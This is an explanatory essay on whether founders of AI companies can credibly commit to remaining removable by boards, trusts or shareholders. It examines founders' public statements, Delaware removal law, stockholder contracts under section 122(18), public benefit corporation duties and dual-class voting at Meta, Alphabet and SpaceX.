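# Can founders of AI companies credibly commit to remaining removable by overseers?

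## What it means for a founder to be removable, and when such a promise binds

In most companies, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Founders of technology companies have often kept enough votes to prevent the board from removing them. This matters more in artificial intelligence, because several people who run leading AI companies say that the technology is too powerful for one person to control. Some of them have added that others can dismiss them, or should be able to. Such a promise is easy to keep while nobody wants to remove the founder, but it is hard to ensure that it will still hold when the founder wants to stay.

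An *overseer* here is any person or body with formal power to dismiss a company's leader or choose those who can: a board, the shareholders, a trust, a nonprofit parent or a regulator. A founder is *removable* from a particular office if an overseer can end their tenure there without their consent. A *credible commitment* is a promise that others can rely on because the person who made it could not break it later, or would lose too much by doing so.

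### What the founders have said

The best-known pledge to remain removable is Sam Altman's. On 22 June 2023, at the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco, the journalist Emily Chang asked Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, why anyone should trust a person with so much power. "You shouldn't," he answered. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* quotes more of his reply: "I don't have super voting shares. The board can fire me." (Supervoting shares carry more votes than ordinary ones and usually serve to keep a founder in control.) Altman called this important and said that the board should eventually open up to include all of humanity, Analytics India Magazine reports. Robison (2023) noted in *Fortune* that he also had no equity in OpenAI, then a $27 billion company. Five months later the board dismissed him, but he was back in the job within days. At Davos in January 2024, he recalled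 his earlier remark and said, "The board did that" (Fortune, 2024).

Elon Musk has said he should remain removable while asking for more votes at Tesla, his electric-car company. On 15 January 2024 he posted that he was uncomfortable building up AI and robotics there without about 25% of the votes: "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned." Otherwise, he would prefer to build products elsewhere. On Tesla's earnings call of 23 July 2025, when he held 13%, he told analysts that he did not want activist shareholders to be able to oust him easily, and that he wanted "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy" (Gerut, 2025, *Elon Musk wants more control of Tesla*). On the next call, on 22 October 2025, he interrupted his finance chief to plead for a $1 trillion pay package. He said he needed enough votes for a strong influence, but "not so much that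 I can't be fired if I ..." (Bloomberg, 2025, *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan*). In the same closing minutes he called the firms advising shareholders to vote no "corporate terrorists" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *With $1 trillion pay package on the line*).

A 25% stake could make Musk hard to remove by shareholder vote, although he said, in remarks quoted by Electrek, that he roughly chose the figure as too small to let him control Tesla "even if I go bonkers". Gerut explains that Tesla's bylaws contain a supermajority rule, under which a shareholder vote needs two thirds of all outstanding shares to pass. Where that rule applies and Musk votes no with 13%, the other shareholders must cast about 77% of their shares against him. If he holds 25%, they must cast about 89%, and any unvoted share has the same effect as a vote on his side. Tesla's board had promised to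 scrap the rule but could not get enough investors to vote. The directors can, however, dismiss the chief executive without a shareholder vote, so Musk's assurance depends much more on the board's willingness to act than on the 25% figure.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can appoint and remove a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the Trust can remove even him through these directors, according to a paraphrase in TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*. He was speaking in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an extended interview with Chang that Bloomberg Originals released on 17 June. Earlier in the year, Fortune (2026) reports, he said on a podcast that he was deeply uneasy about how quickly and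 accidentally power had gathered in a few AI companies.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, has had less reason to pledge that he will remain removable. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, so its head works for a parent company and has no separate shareholders to win over. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive and became chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as formalising a move away from daily management and does not suggest that he was dismissed.

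Mark Zuckerberg has argued for years that it is an advantage for a founder to be hard to remove. In 2015 he wrote that if a founder controls the company, "it is very difficult for investors to fire you", and Fortune (2015) quotes him as saying that a chief executive can then ignore a couple of bad quarters. In 2019 he told Facebook's staff that without voting control "there were several points where I would've been fired". City AM's *Mark Zuckerberg says control over Facebook prevented him being fired* reproduces the remark from leaked transcripts.

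Zuckerberg confirms from his own experience that control of votes decides whether a founder survives a quarrel with the board. The pledges from Altman, Amodei and Musk commit them to less than they seem to. Altman and Amodei described a power that somebody else held at the time, and Musk described a balance he would like to have. In these statements, none of them promised to leave without a fight or to keep the rules as they are.

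### From shareholders to chief executive

Shareholders normally elect the *directors*, who supervise the company as its board. The directors appoint and dismiss the *officers*, the executives who run the company day to day, led by the chief executive. Shareholders who want a new chief executive must therefore persuade the board or replace it. The *charter* and the *bylaws* set the details. The charter is the company's highest internal document, and the board and shareholders amend it together. The bylaws rank lower and are easier to change.

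Some AI companies have given another body the shareholders' usual power to choose some or all directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes every director of OpenAI's commercial company, and Anthropic's trust does the same for four of seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The directors still decide whether to dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's trust therefore cannot dismiss Amodei itself and has to rely on the directors it chooses, who may disagree with it once they take their seats.

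A founder can lose three things, which news reports tend to conflate: the executive job, which the board can take away; the board seat, which is controlled by whoever elects directors; and the votes, which come with shares and which a board cannot normally confiscate. A founder who loses only the job is still a director and can argue in board meetings for a return. If the founder also loses the seat but still holds most of the votes for directors, they can elect a friendlier board, which can restore the job. Saying that a founder "can be fired" therefore means little without specifying the position. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the three directors whom the trust does not appoint. Directors chosen by the trust could remove Amodei as chief executive, but this would not reduce the founders' share of the vote.

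Both companies are also *public benefit corporations* (PBCs), a status often mistaken for a form of outside control. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. This widens what directors may consider, but it does not determine who elects them or who can dismiss the chief executive. One person can therefore have complete control of a company with a public purpose in its charter. In 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit with Musk as co-chair, and its founders were negotiating over a commercial arm. That September, Musk registered a PBC as the future home of the work. According to OpenAI (2024), he was at the same time demanding a majority of the equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive. OpenAI published this account during a lawsuit with Musk and chose its documents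 accordingly, but the legal point does not depend on the account being fair.

### Why a sincere promise may not hold

The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed the underlying problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to release his victim, but fears that the victim will talk to the police. The victim gladly promises silence, but both men know he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to give the kidnapper something he could use for blackmail. This makes the victim vulnerable, so the kidnapper can believe his promise.

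Oliver Williamson, who studied how firms hold one another to long contracts, developed the same idea in a 1983 article on credible commitments. He used the word "hostage" for something valuable that a party hands over and forfeits if it breaks its word. With a good hostage, even a partner who expects the worst can rely on the deal. A founder can therefore make removability credible either by giving someone else the power of dismissal, under rules the founder cannot rewrite, or by arranging to lose something that matters if they resist removal.

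Removability and binding promises matter because founders' intentions can change. Two of OpenAI's co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, raised this problem during talks in 2017. On 20 September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of them both, in an email that later became a court exhibit and is printed in full in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). Sutskever and Brockman feared that, once the company made real progress, he would retain "absolute control of the company despite current intent to the contrary". They offered to give up equity and personal control themselves and to make themselves "easily firable". They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, when his stated reasons kept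 changing. Within hours, Musk broke off the discussions and said that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying.

Musk had told his colleagues that their ability to leave was their greatest power over him. In that email they disagreed, arguing that a company on its way to AGI would matter far more than any individual in it. If they were right, then as a company gets closer to AGI, its founder has more reason to keep control and everyone else has less leverage over the founder.

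A simple condition, offered purely as an illustration, makes the first half of this precise. Suppose that going quietly is worth zero to the founder. Let *p* be the chance that resistance succeeds, *B* the value to the founder of staying, *C* the penalty for trying and failing, and *K* the cost of trying at all. The founder resists if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *K*

which is the same as saying that *p* exceeds (*C* + *K*) / (*B* + *C*). Take *C* = 50 and *K* = 5. If staying is worth 100, the founder resists only with a chance of success above 55/150, or about 37%. If staying is worth 1,000, the threshold drops to 55/1,050, or about 5%. The founder's character is the same in both cases, and so are the rules. All that has changed is the size of the prize, so somebody who promised in good faith at *B* = 100 may well fight at *B* = 1,000. The prize has grown on roughly that scale in this industry.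 OpenAI was a $27 billion company when Altman made his pledge, and three years later Chang could put Anthropic's valuation to Amodei as nearly a trillion dollars.

Penalties have to grow with the value of staying if they are to remain as strong a deterrent. To bring the threshold back to 37% at *B* = 1,000, the penalty would have to rise from 50 to about 570. Alternatively, the rules can lower *p*, the chance that resistance succeeds. If *p* is only 1% and the costs are unchanged from the original example, resistance makes sense only when staying is worth more than 5,450. Good legal drafting lowers *p* mostly by closing off the lawful routes back. It does less about unlawful or informal ones, such as a staff walkout.

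The condition leaves out at least two things. First, *B* need not be money. A leader who believes that the fate of a dangerous technology depends on who is in charge will put an enormous value on staying and will feel a duty to resist removal. Altman is an awkward case for the theory of hostages because he has no equity to forfeit, and he said in 2023 that he had enough money and wanted an interesting life and impact. Second, the condition assumes that the overseer will attempt the dismissal, but an overseer who expects to lose a fight may never try.

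### The case for a founder who cannot be dismissed

It does not follow that every founder should be removable. Facebook's history gives Zuckerberg's argument some support. On an earnings call in April 2016, he said control had let him refuse Yahoo's offer of about $1 billion for Facebook in 2006, put the quality of the mobile product ahead of quick advertising revenue in 2012, and spend $1 billion on Instagram that same year (Fortune, 2016). Refusing Yahoo upset his board at a time when Facebook had 10 million users and Myspace had 100 million. If the directors had had the power to replace him, they might easily have done so and sold the company.

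The list is weak evidence, because the beneficiary of the arrangement drew it up and it includes only decisions that turned out well. It is also a list of commercial successes, whereas the AI founders' claim concerns a mission that investors might want to sacrifice. Amodei gives a better example of that conflict. He told Chang that withholding Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, had hurt Anthropic commercially, and that cutting off users in China had cost several hundred million dollars, then a significant share of revenue. A board that answered only to impatient shareholders could have dismissed him for either decision. Somebody who thinks those decisions were right has a reason to want him protected from dismissal.

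Overseers who are not supposed to put profit first can still make bad decisions. Many directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the commercial company, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". A public regulator would not solve the problem either, at least for Amodei, who says he fears this technology in the hands of governments as well as companies.

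The reply is that these objections apply only to particular overseers. Zuckerberg's complaint is about investors who focus on the next quarter, and it applies much less to trustees who own no shares. Protecting the founder also requires trusting someone's character, but it places that trust in one person and leaves no way to withdraw it. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who as OpenAI directors voted to dismiss Altman, later went further in an *Economist* article that Time quotes. They argued that without external oversight, self-regulation "will end up unenforceable", however good the intentions, because the profits at stake are so large.

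The case for keeping founders removable depends largely on which mistake is easier to repair. A board that dismisses a good chief executive does damage, but it can appoint another or even ask the first one back. If nobody can dismiss a bad one, shareholders and staff have to wait for him to change his mind. This difference favours removability, though less strongly for anyone who thinks a mission-minded founder is irreplaceable and a single error by an overseer could hand the company to people who care only about returns.

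### Five questions for any device

"The board can fire me" accurately described OpenAI in June 2023, but it left out most of what determines whether a dismissal lasts. Five questions cover the missing factors, and they apply whether overseers hold their power through a class of shares, a trust or a government veto.

1. Who can remove the founder, and from which office? A power over the executive job may leave the board seat and the votes untouched. The number of steps matters as well, since a body that acts through directors depends on their agreement.

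2. Who chooses that overseer, and who can dismiss it? A founder who picks the board has gone a long way towards picking its verdict. Anthropic's founders had a hand in selecting the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

3. Who can change the rule? A right that sits in the bylaws may last only until the next board meeting, while one in the charter usually needs the shareholders' consent too. That is little comfort if the founder holds most of the votes. Rules that hardly anyone can change have their own price, because they preserve mistakes along with safeguards.

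4. Does the overseer learn enough to act? Directors see much of the company through the chief executive whom they are supposed to judge. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, its stated complaint was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Outsiders are worse placed still, as Aprill points out, because companies need not publish much about how they govern themselves.

5. Does the company keep working after the dismissal, so that it holds? *Entrenchment*, the protection of a leader from dismissal, can come from votes or contracts, but it can also come from plain dependence. If the engineers will follow the founder out of the door, or the investors will stop paying, the overseer has to weigh taking the founder back against presiding over what is left. Musk's post of January 2024 drew on that kind of strength. With 13% of Tesla's shares he could not outvote the other owners, but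 he could tell them that he might build the next products somewhere else.

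## How Delaware law lets directors and chief executives be removed

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so any promise their leaders make about dismissal is subject to Delaware company law. Founders can reincorporate a company in Texas, as Musk did with Tesla, or in Nevada. In Delaware, disputes over who runs a company go to the Court of Chancery, a specialist court whose judges decide without a jury.

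### Removing a director

Under section 141(k) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote in board elections may remove any director, or the whole board, "with or without cause". They need a majority of all the votes that could be cast, not only of those cast. If a founder's supervoting shares give him that majority, he can remove any other director, and the other shareholders cannot use the rule to remove him.

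Directors cannot remove each other, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. In *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), the Court of Chancery applied section 141(k) to strike down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board. A founder dismissed as chief executive therefore keeps his board seat, unless the seat is reserved for the chief executive.

The main exception is the *classified board*, whose members usually serve three-year terms, with a third of the seats up for election each year. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders can remove these directors only for cause. Section 141(k) does not define cause, but a disagreement over strategy or when to release a model would probably not qualify. Without cause, challengers must win two annual elections in a row to gain a majority, and a company can hold those elections thirteen months apart. Reder and Onyeador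 (2017), in *Doubling Down on "Plain Language"*, report that investors have pressed companies to give up classified boards, and that the share of S&P 500 companies with one fell from 32.1% in 2011 to 10.9% in 2015. After a company's first bylaws are in place, its directors cannot introduce a classified board without a shareholder vote.

A smaller exception covers cumulative voting, which lets shareholders cast all their votes for one candidate. Shareholders then can't remove a single director without cause if the votes against removal would have been enough to elect that director. On a nine-member board, slightly more than a tenth of the votes can elect one director. A founder with 13% could therefore keep his seat even if every other shareholder voted to remove him without cause, unless they removed the entire board at once.

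A charter may also let one class of shares elect particular directors, as Anthropic's does for the directors its trust chooses. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause.

Companies have tried to make removal harder through their own rules. VAALCO Energy, an oil company, gave up its classified board in 2009 but kept clauses in its charter and bylaws that let shareholders remove directors only for cause. Several shareholders sued in December 2015, and Vice Chancellor Travis Laster struck the clauses down on the 21st. VAALCO's lawyers had listed 179 other companies with similar provisions. Laster compared this to a child's plea that all the other kids are doing it, and he blamed any upset on "people not reading the statute", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Throws Out 'Everybody Does It' Defense in Shareholder Class Action* (2016). VAALCO then agreed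 to changes to its board.

Nutrisystem, a diet company on VAALCO's list, responded by deleting its own for-cause clause, but its bylaws still required two thirds of the votes to remove a director. The directors argued that because section 141(k) provides that a majority "may" remove directors, the company could require a larger vote. In *Frechter v. Zier* (2017), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock called this an unnatural reading. The word "may" lets a majority choose whether to remove directors, and a two-thirds bylaw would take that choice away.

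This protects shareholders less than it seems to. Zeberkiewicz and Norman (2017), in an article also called *Frechter v. Zier*, point out that section 102(b)(4) expressly allows a charter to require a larger vote than the statute does. On their reading, Nutrisystem's rule failed because it was in the bylaws rather than the charter. Directors already in office cannot raise the required vote by themselves, but founders who write the charter before outsiders invest can include a classified board or a two-thirds vote for removal.

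### Dismissing a chief executive

Under section 142, the bylaws or the board determine how officers are chosen and how long they serve. An officer stays until a successor takes over or until "earlier resignation or removal", but the section does not identify who can remove an officer. Courts have concluded that the board can, based on section 141(a), which puts the company's business under the board's direction.

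By default, a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present can act for the board, so if five members of a nine-person board meet, three of them can dismiss the chief executive. But a company can raise this threshold more easily than the one for removing directors. Section 141(b) permits a bylaw that requires more directors' votes, such as seven out of nine, and section 141(d) permits a charter to give one director more votes than the others. *Frechter* does not prevent either change, because it concerns the shareholders' vote on directors. After either change, the founder could still truthfully say that the board can fire him, even if doing so had become harder.

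Shareholders cannot dismiss a chief executive without going through the board, even if they hold most of the votes. John Gorman controlled a majority of the votes at Westech Capital, a financial company in Texas. In July 2014 he used them to adopt a bylaw that let shareholders dismiss officers, then dismissed the chief executive, Gary Salamone, and elected himself as the replacement. Salamone carried on as chief executive. At a telephone board meeting the following February, Gorman and an ally moved to dismiss him again, but the other three participants voted to adjourn. Gorman and his ally then reconvened on another line and voted by themselves to dismiss Salamone.

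Neither attempt worked. In *Gorman v. Salamone*, Vice Chancellor Noble (2015) held that removing a chief executive is a substantive business decision, so a bylaw cannot take it from the board. He also foresaw an endless loop in which shareholders install an executive, the board replaces that executive, and the shareholders start again. The vote on the second telephone line failed because two directors were not a majority of the board. Noble wrote that a majority shareholder in Gorman's position should use his votes to change the board.

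Unlike Gorman's bylaw, a charter can expressly reserve the dismissal of officers to shareholders, according to Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*. Section 141(a) also allows a charter to give the board's powers to other people. In principle, then, founders could let an outside body dismiss them without relying on directors to act. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done so.

An employment contract mostly affects how much a company must pay when it dismisses an officer. The general rule, according to a treatise that Noble quotes, is that officers, "absent a contract, serve at the pleasure of the board". A contract can promise severance pay, or define "cause" so narrowly that the company nearly always has to pay it. But section 122(5) makes any contract that gives an officer authority to act for the company subject to the board's powers under section 141(a). Courts also seldom force an employer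 to keep someone on, so a founder dismissed in breach of contract can normally expect compensation rather than reinstatement.

Severance can make removal easier if the founder forfeits it by fighting. In the previous section's illustration, a founder who valued staying at 100 resisted removal when the chance of success exceeded about 37%. Severance worth 30 raises that threshold to 85/150, or about 57%. But if the founder values staying at 1,000, the same severance raises the threshold only from 5% to 8%.

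### One promise in four places

Suppose a company has nine directors, all elected every year, and a founder who is chief executive and holds 55% of the votes. He promises that the board may dismiss him by simple majority. How firmly that promise binds him depends on where it is written.

| Where the promise is | Who can undo it | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | The founder, or anyone who can change the company's rules | Nobody can enforce it as a rule; investors might claim that it misled them |
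| Bylaw | Shareholders by majority; also the directors, if the charter lets them amend bylaws | Shareholders and directors, in the Court of Chancery |
| Charter clause | The board and a majority of all shareholder votes, together | Shareholders and directors, in the Court of Chancery |
| Charter clause protected by a class vote | The board, a majority of all votes and the protected class, together | The same people, including the holder of the protected class if the company ignores its veto |

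Altman's remark of June 2023 was a press statement. The founder in this example can make his words meaningless without retracting them by having the bylaws changed so that dismissal requires the votes of seven directors.

Putting the promise in the bylaws prevents that only until somebody amends them. Under section 109 of the Delaware Code, shareholders always keep the power to amend bylaws, so a founder with 55% of the votes can do it alone. Requiring a supermajority to amend a bylaw can fail too. In *Frankino v. Gleason* (1999), a shareholder with 55% wanted to enlarge a board and fill the new seats. Amending the relevant article of the bylaws required an 80% vote, but the 80% rule was in another article that a simple majority could amend. He repealed the rule, then amended the article it had protected, and the court upheld both steps.

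Directors have less freedom when they rewrite bylaws to protect themselves, because the court also asks whether they acted fairly. Shorewood Packaging's board, facing a takeover by Chesapeake Corporation, raised the vote that shareholders needed to amend the bylaws to two thirds, and later lowered it to 60%. Because management controlled 24% of the stock, a challenger would have needed about 79% of the remaining shares even at 60%. As Zeberkiewicz and Norman recount, the court struck the bylaw down in 2000, finding that the directors had mainly wanted to make themselves harder to remove. But somebody has to bring such a lawsuit, which takes time and money.

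A charter clause is firmer because neither the board nor the stockholders can change it alone. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, the board must first adopt a resolution declaring the amendment advisable, and then the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. The clause also overrides any conflicting bylaw, which rules out the seven-director trick. But a founder with 55% of the votes could still change the clause soon enough by removing the directors under section 141(k), electing others who will propose the amendment, and voting it through. A founder with 30% would need a willing board and the support of other stockholders holding more than 20% of the votes.

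With a class vote, the founder cannot decide alone, provided that somebody independent holds the class. Delaware gives a class an automatic vote only on changes that harm the rights of its own shares, and changing a clause about dismissing the chief executive probably does not qualify, so the drafters must write the class's veto into the charter. Section 242(b)(4) then closes the gap that Frankino used, because the company can repeal a requirement for a greater vote only by that same vote. The founder's 55% is no longer enough, and the protection depends on whether the holder of the class will resist him and whether it can sell its shares to his friends.

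Even the strongest version of the clause, which lets the board dismiss the founder, does not stop the same simple majority from reappointing him the next day. A founder who wanted dismissal to last would also need a rule about rehiring.

### Contracts that tie the board's hands

Founders can also bypass the charter by signing a contract with their own company. Ken Moelis did so in 2014, when he took his investment bank, Moelis & Company, public. According to Quimbee's summary of *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*, the board needed his approval before doing virtually anything. He could therefore presumably veto his own dismissal. The agreement also gave him control over the make-up of the board's committees and in effect let him choose most of the directors.

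A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In February 2024 Laster, the judge in *VAALCO*, held that various provisions of the agreement were invalid under section 141(a). Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024) describes the ruling as affecting provisions in common use. Delaware's legislature reacted by enacting section 122(18), which took effect on 1 August 2024. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Corporate Law 2024 Year in Review* lists *Moelis* and two later cases as the background to the new section.

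The new section lets a company make contracts with current or prospective shareholders, agreeing not to take specified actions or to take them only with someone's consent. The board decides what the company should receive in return, and no shareholder vote is needed. A term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter or would be unlawful in a charter, so a contract cannot revive VAALCO's for-cause clause. But a charter may lawfully restrict the board's power over officers, so it seems that a contract may now do so too.

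The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision on 20 January 2026 without deciding whether he had been right. It held that the fund had sued too late. The provisions were at most "voidable", meaning they stood until successfully challenged. The fund's claim dated from 2014, and Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision* reports that it had three years to sue, by analogy with the ordinary time limit. The court did not rule on the substance of section 122(18). It also cancelled a $6 million award of lawyers' fees, according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*.

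Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time Barred* (2026) concludes that shareholders will find such challenges harder in practice. The three-year limit seems especially problematic for shareholders in AI companies that stay private for years, because a founder could sign a protective agreement early on and people who buy shares at the public offering might not discover it until the limit has passed.

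The wording of section 122(18) also allows a founder to use it to bind himself instead. A company could promise to get a shareholder's consent before rehiring a dismissed chief executive or raising the board vote needed to dismiss one. If the company broke the promise, the shareholder could sue on the contract. This works only if the other party is independent of the founder, since the parties to a contract can usually agree to cancel it. The other party also has to own shares or be about to, which excludes a regulator or a safety institute that owns none, but a nonprofit or a trust with a single share would qualify.

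In practice the section is more useful for entrenching a founder. He is usually a large shareholder, negotiates with directors he may have chosen, and needs no vote from other shareholders. Under the section's last qualification, a contractual restriction is not contrary to the charter merely because the charter authorises the board to take the restricted action. On a plain reading, an earlier charter clause stating that the board "may dismiss the founder" would not defeat a contract that requires his consent, unless the clause expressly forbade such contracts.

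### What public benefit status adds

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so section 365 of the Delaware Code requires their directors to balance profit, the interests of the people affected and the company's public purpose. A board that dismissed a commercially successful founder for neglecting safety could cite this duty if investors complained.

The duty has a safe harbour that makes directors' decisions very hard to challenge. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director an interested party. These rules protect a board equally whether it keeps or dismisses a reckless founder.

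Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At a private company worth $1 trillion, that is about $20 billion of stock. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need only 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Listing would therefore let many more of an AI company's investors sue, though they would still have to overcome the safe harbour.

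In *Drakes Landing*, decided on 29 July 2026, the Court of Chancery applied these rules to a change of control for the first time. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was short of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders, which already held about a quarter of its common stock, offered new money in return for the right to convert their debt into shares at a steep discount. Converting in full would give them 85% of the company. A committee of independent directors approved the deal without a shareholder vote, and other shareholders sued.

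The court dismissed the case. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and complained only that it had not looked hard enough for a better price. The court held that plaintiffs trying to show that directors of such a company were uninformed must allege facts about all three interests the directors have to balance. The plaintiffs could also have tried to show that the deal was so one-sided that no reasonable person would have made it, but they did not.

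The ruling also affects removal. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control generally have to seek the best price for shareholders (the *Revlon* duty). The court held that this duty does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation, though it left open whether judges should still examine their decisions more closely than usual. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) notes that some lawyers regard public benefit status as a "sweet pill", a defence against a bidder who offers more money but does not support the mission. The same defence could keep out a buyer who planned to replace the founder. But MPower's directors were free to give two lenders the chance to take 85% of the company, and with it the votes that elect the board.

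None of this lets the public demand a dismissal. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by what the company does. Somebody harmed by an AI system may have other legal claims, but cannot use this duty to make the board reconsider its chief executive. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Section 124 refers to suits by the state's attorney general to dissolve a company or stop it from conducting unauthorised business, but it does not let the attorney general choose who runs one.

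## Shares with extra votes, and clauses that end them

A founder who holds most of the votes can replace the directors and so undo nearly every safeguard that company law offers. Few founders still own half of a company once it is large, so most who keep a majority of the votes do it with dual-class shares. The company sells the public ordinary shares with one vote each, while the founder keeps supervoting shares, usually with ten votes each. Both kinds normally earn the same dividend.

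### How small a stake is enough

Suppose each of the founder's shares carries *k* votes, every other share carries one, and the founder's shares are a fraction *x* of the total. The founder's part of the vote is then

*kx* / (*kx* + 1 − *x*)

Suppose a founder holds a fraction *x* of the equity in shares with *k* votes each, and every other share has one vote. The founder has a majority of the votes when *kx* is greater than 1 − *x*, or when *x* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). At ten votes a share, the founder needs just over 1/11 of the equity, or about 9.1%. At twenty votes, about 4.8% is enough. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel calculated such thresholds in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019).

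Non-voting shares further reduce the equity a founder needs to keep control. If they make up a fraction *n* of all shares, the founder needs only (1 − *n*)/(*k* + 1) of the equity. With ten votes a share and half the equity non-voting, that is 4.5%. The company can also keep issuing non-voting shares indefinitely to pay staff and buy other firms without reducing the founder's share of the votes. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, sold only non-voting shares to the public when it listed in 2017.

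The formula assumes that one person holds all the supervoting shares. When several founders hold them, the votes protect whoever can assemble a majority, and the others can still lose their jobs. Groupon's three co-founders held shares with 150 votes each, but the board dismissed one of them, the chief executive Andrew Mason, in February 2013. Another co-founder, Eric Lefkofsky, helped run the company in his place.

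### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX in 2026

Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 2.196 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 342 million Class B shares with ten votes each. Class B is therefore 13.5% of the equity and 60.9% of the vote. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the Class B shares, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Since Class B shares become Class A when he sells them, he could sell about a third of his holding before his share of the total vote fell to half.

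Meta's directors could still vote to dismiss Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive, but his votes would let him reverse the decision. At the 2026 annual meeting, shareholders again proposed ending the share structure that gives him this power. In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the board opposes the change on the grounds that the structure lets directors and managers concentrate on the long term and that the board already provides independent oversight. The second reason is weak for dismissal decisions, because Zuckerberg controls the election of the directors who oversee him.

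Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has three classes of shares. Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten and Class C shares have none. The *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) therefore limits voting to Class A and Class B holders. Class B makes up about 7% of the shares and 59% of the votes. Because roughly 45% of the equity is in Class C, a single holder of Class B could control the company with about 5% of its shares. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have about 53% of the votes between them, but neither has a majority alone. Alphabet's extra votes thus protect two founders who sit on the board but do not run the company. The directors they elect can dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in the ordinary way.

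Musk has gone much further at SpaceX, which has owned his AI company xAI since February 2026. According to its amended prospectus of 3 June (*S-1/A*, 2026), he would hold about 82% of the votes after the public offering. Three provisions also protect him.

Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight. Musk has 91.6% of Class B, so he can choose those five, and he has enough votes overall to choose the other three.

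Second, a special clause covers Musk's positions. Article VIII of SpaceX's charter, the *Restated Certificate of Formation of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* signed on 15 June, provides that "If willing, the Founder shall serve as" chairman and chief executive. Removing him from either post, or from his seat as a director, takes a majority of Class B in addition to any approval the board must give, and the Deccan Chronicle's headline, *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, is accurate. The other seven directors could not remove him on their own, even by a unanimous vote.

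Third, nobody can amend Article VIII without a majority of Class B. In Delaware terms this is a charter clause behind a class vote, the firmest of the four places where a promise of removability could go. Musk has used it for the opposite promise. (SpaceX left Delaware for Texas in 2024.)

He could keep this protection with a far smaller stake than the voting formula suggests. Class B shares turn into Class A when he sells them, so Class B shrinks. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares, and he only needs more than that. By the June figures, he could sell roughly nine tenths of his Class B and all his Class A, keep 3.6% of the company and 22% of the total vote, and still elect five of the eight directors and block his own removal. If the other holders converted all their Class B shares, he would need only one. The June figures are approximate, since the final charter authorises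 slightly fewer Class B shares than the outstanding number projected in the prospectus.

Some of his votes come from shares he has not earned yet. In 2026 the board granted him 1.3 billion Class B shares on conditions that include a Mars colony of at least one million people and data centres off the Earth. These shares already give him 13 billion votes, compared with 7.4 billion for all existing Class A shares. He would still have control without them, with about 78% of the votes, but the grant lets him sell many more shares without losing it.

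| | Meta | Alphabet | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervoting shares, as part of all shares | 13.5% | About 7% | About 44% |
| Founders' votes | Zuckerberg, about 61% | Page and Brin together, about 53% | Musk, about 82% |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The board | The board | The board and a majority of Class B, both |
| Who chooses most of the board | Zuckerberg | Page and Brin, if they agree | Musk |
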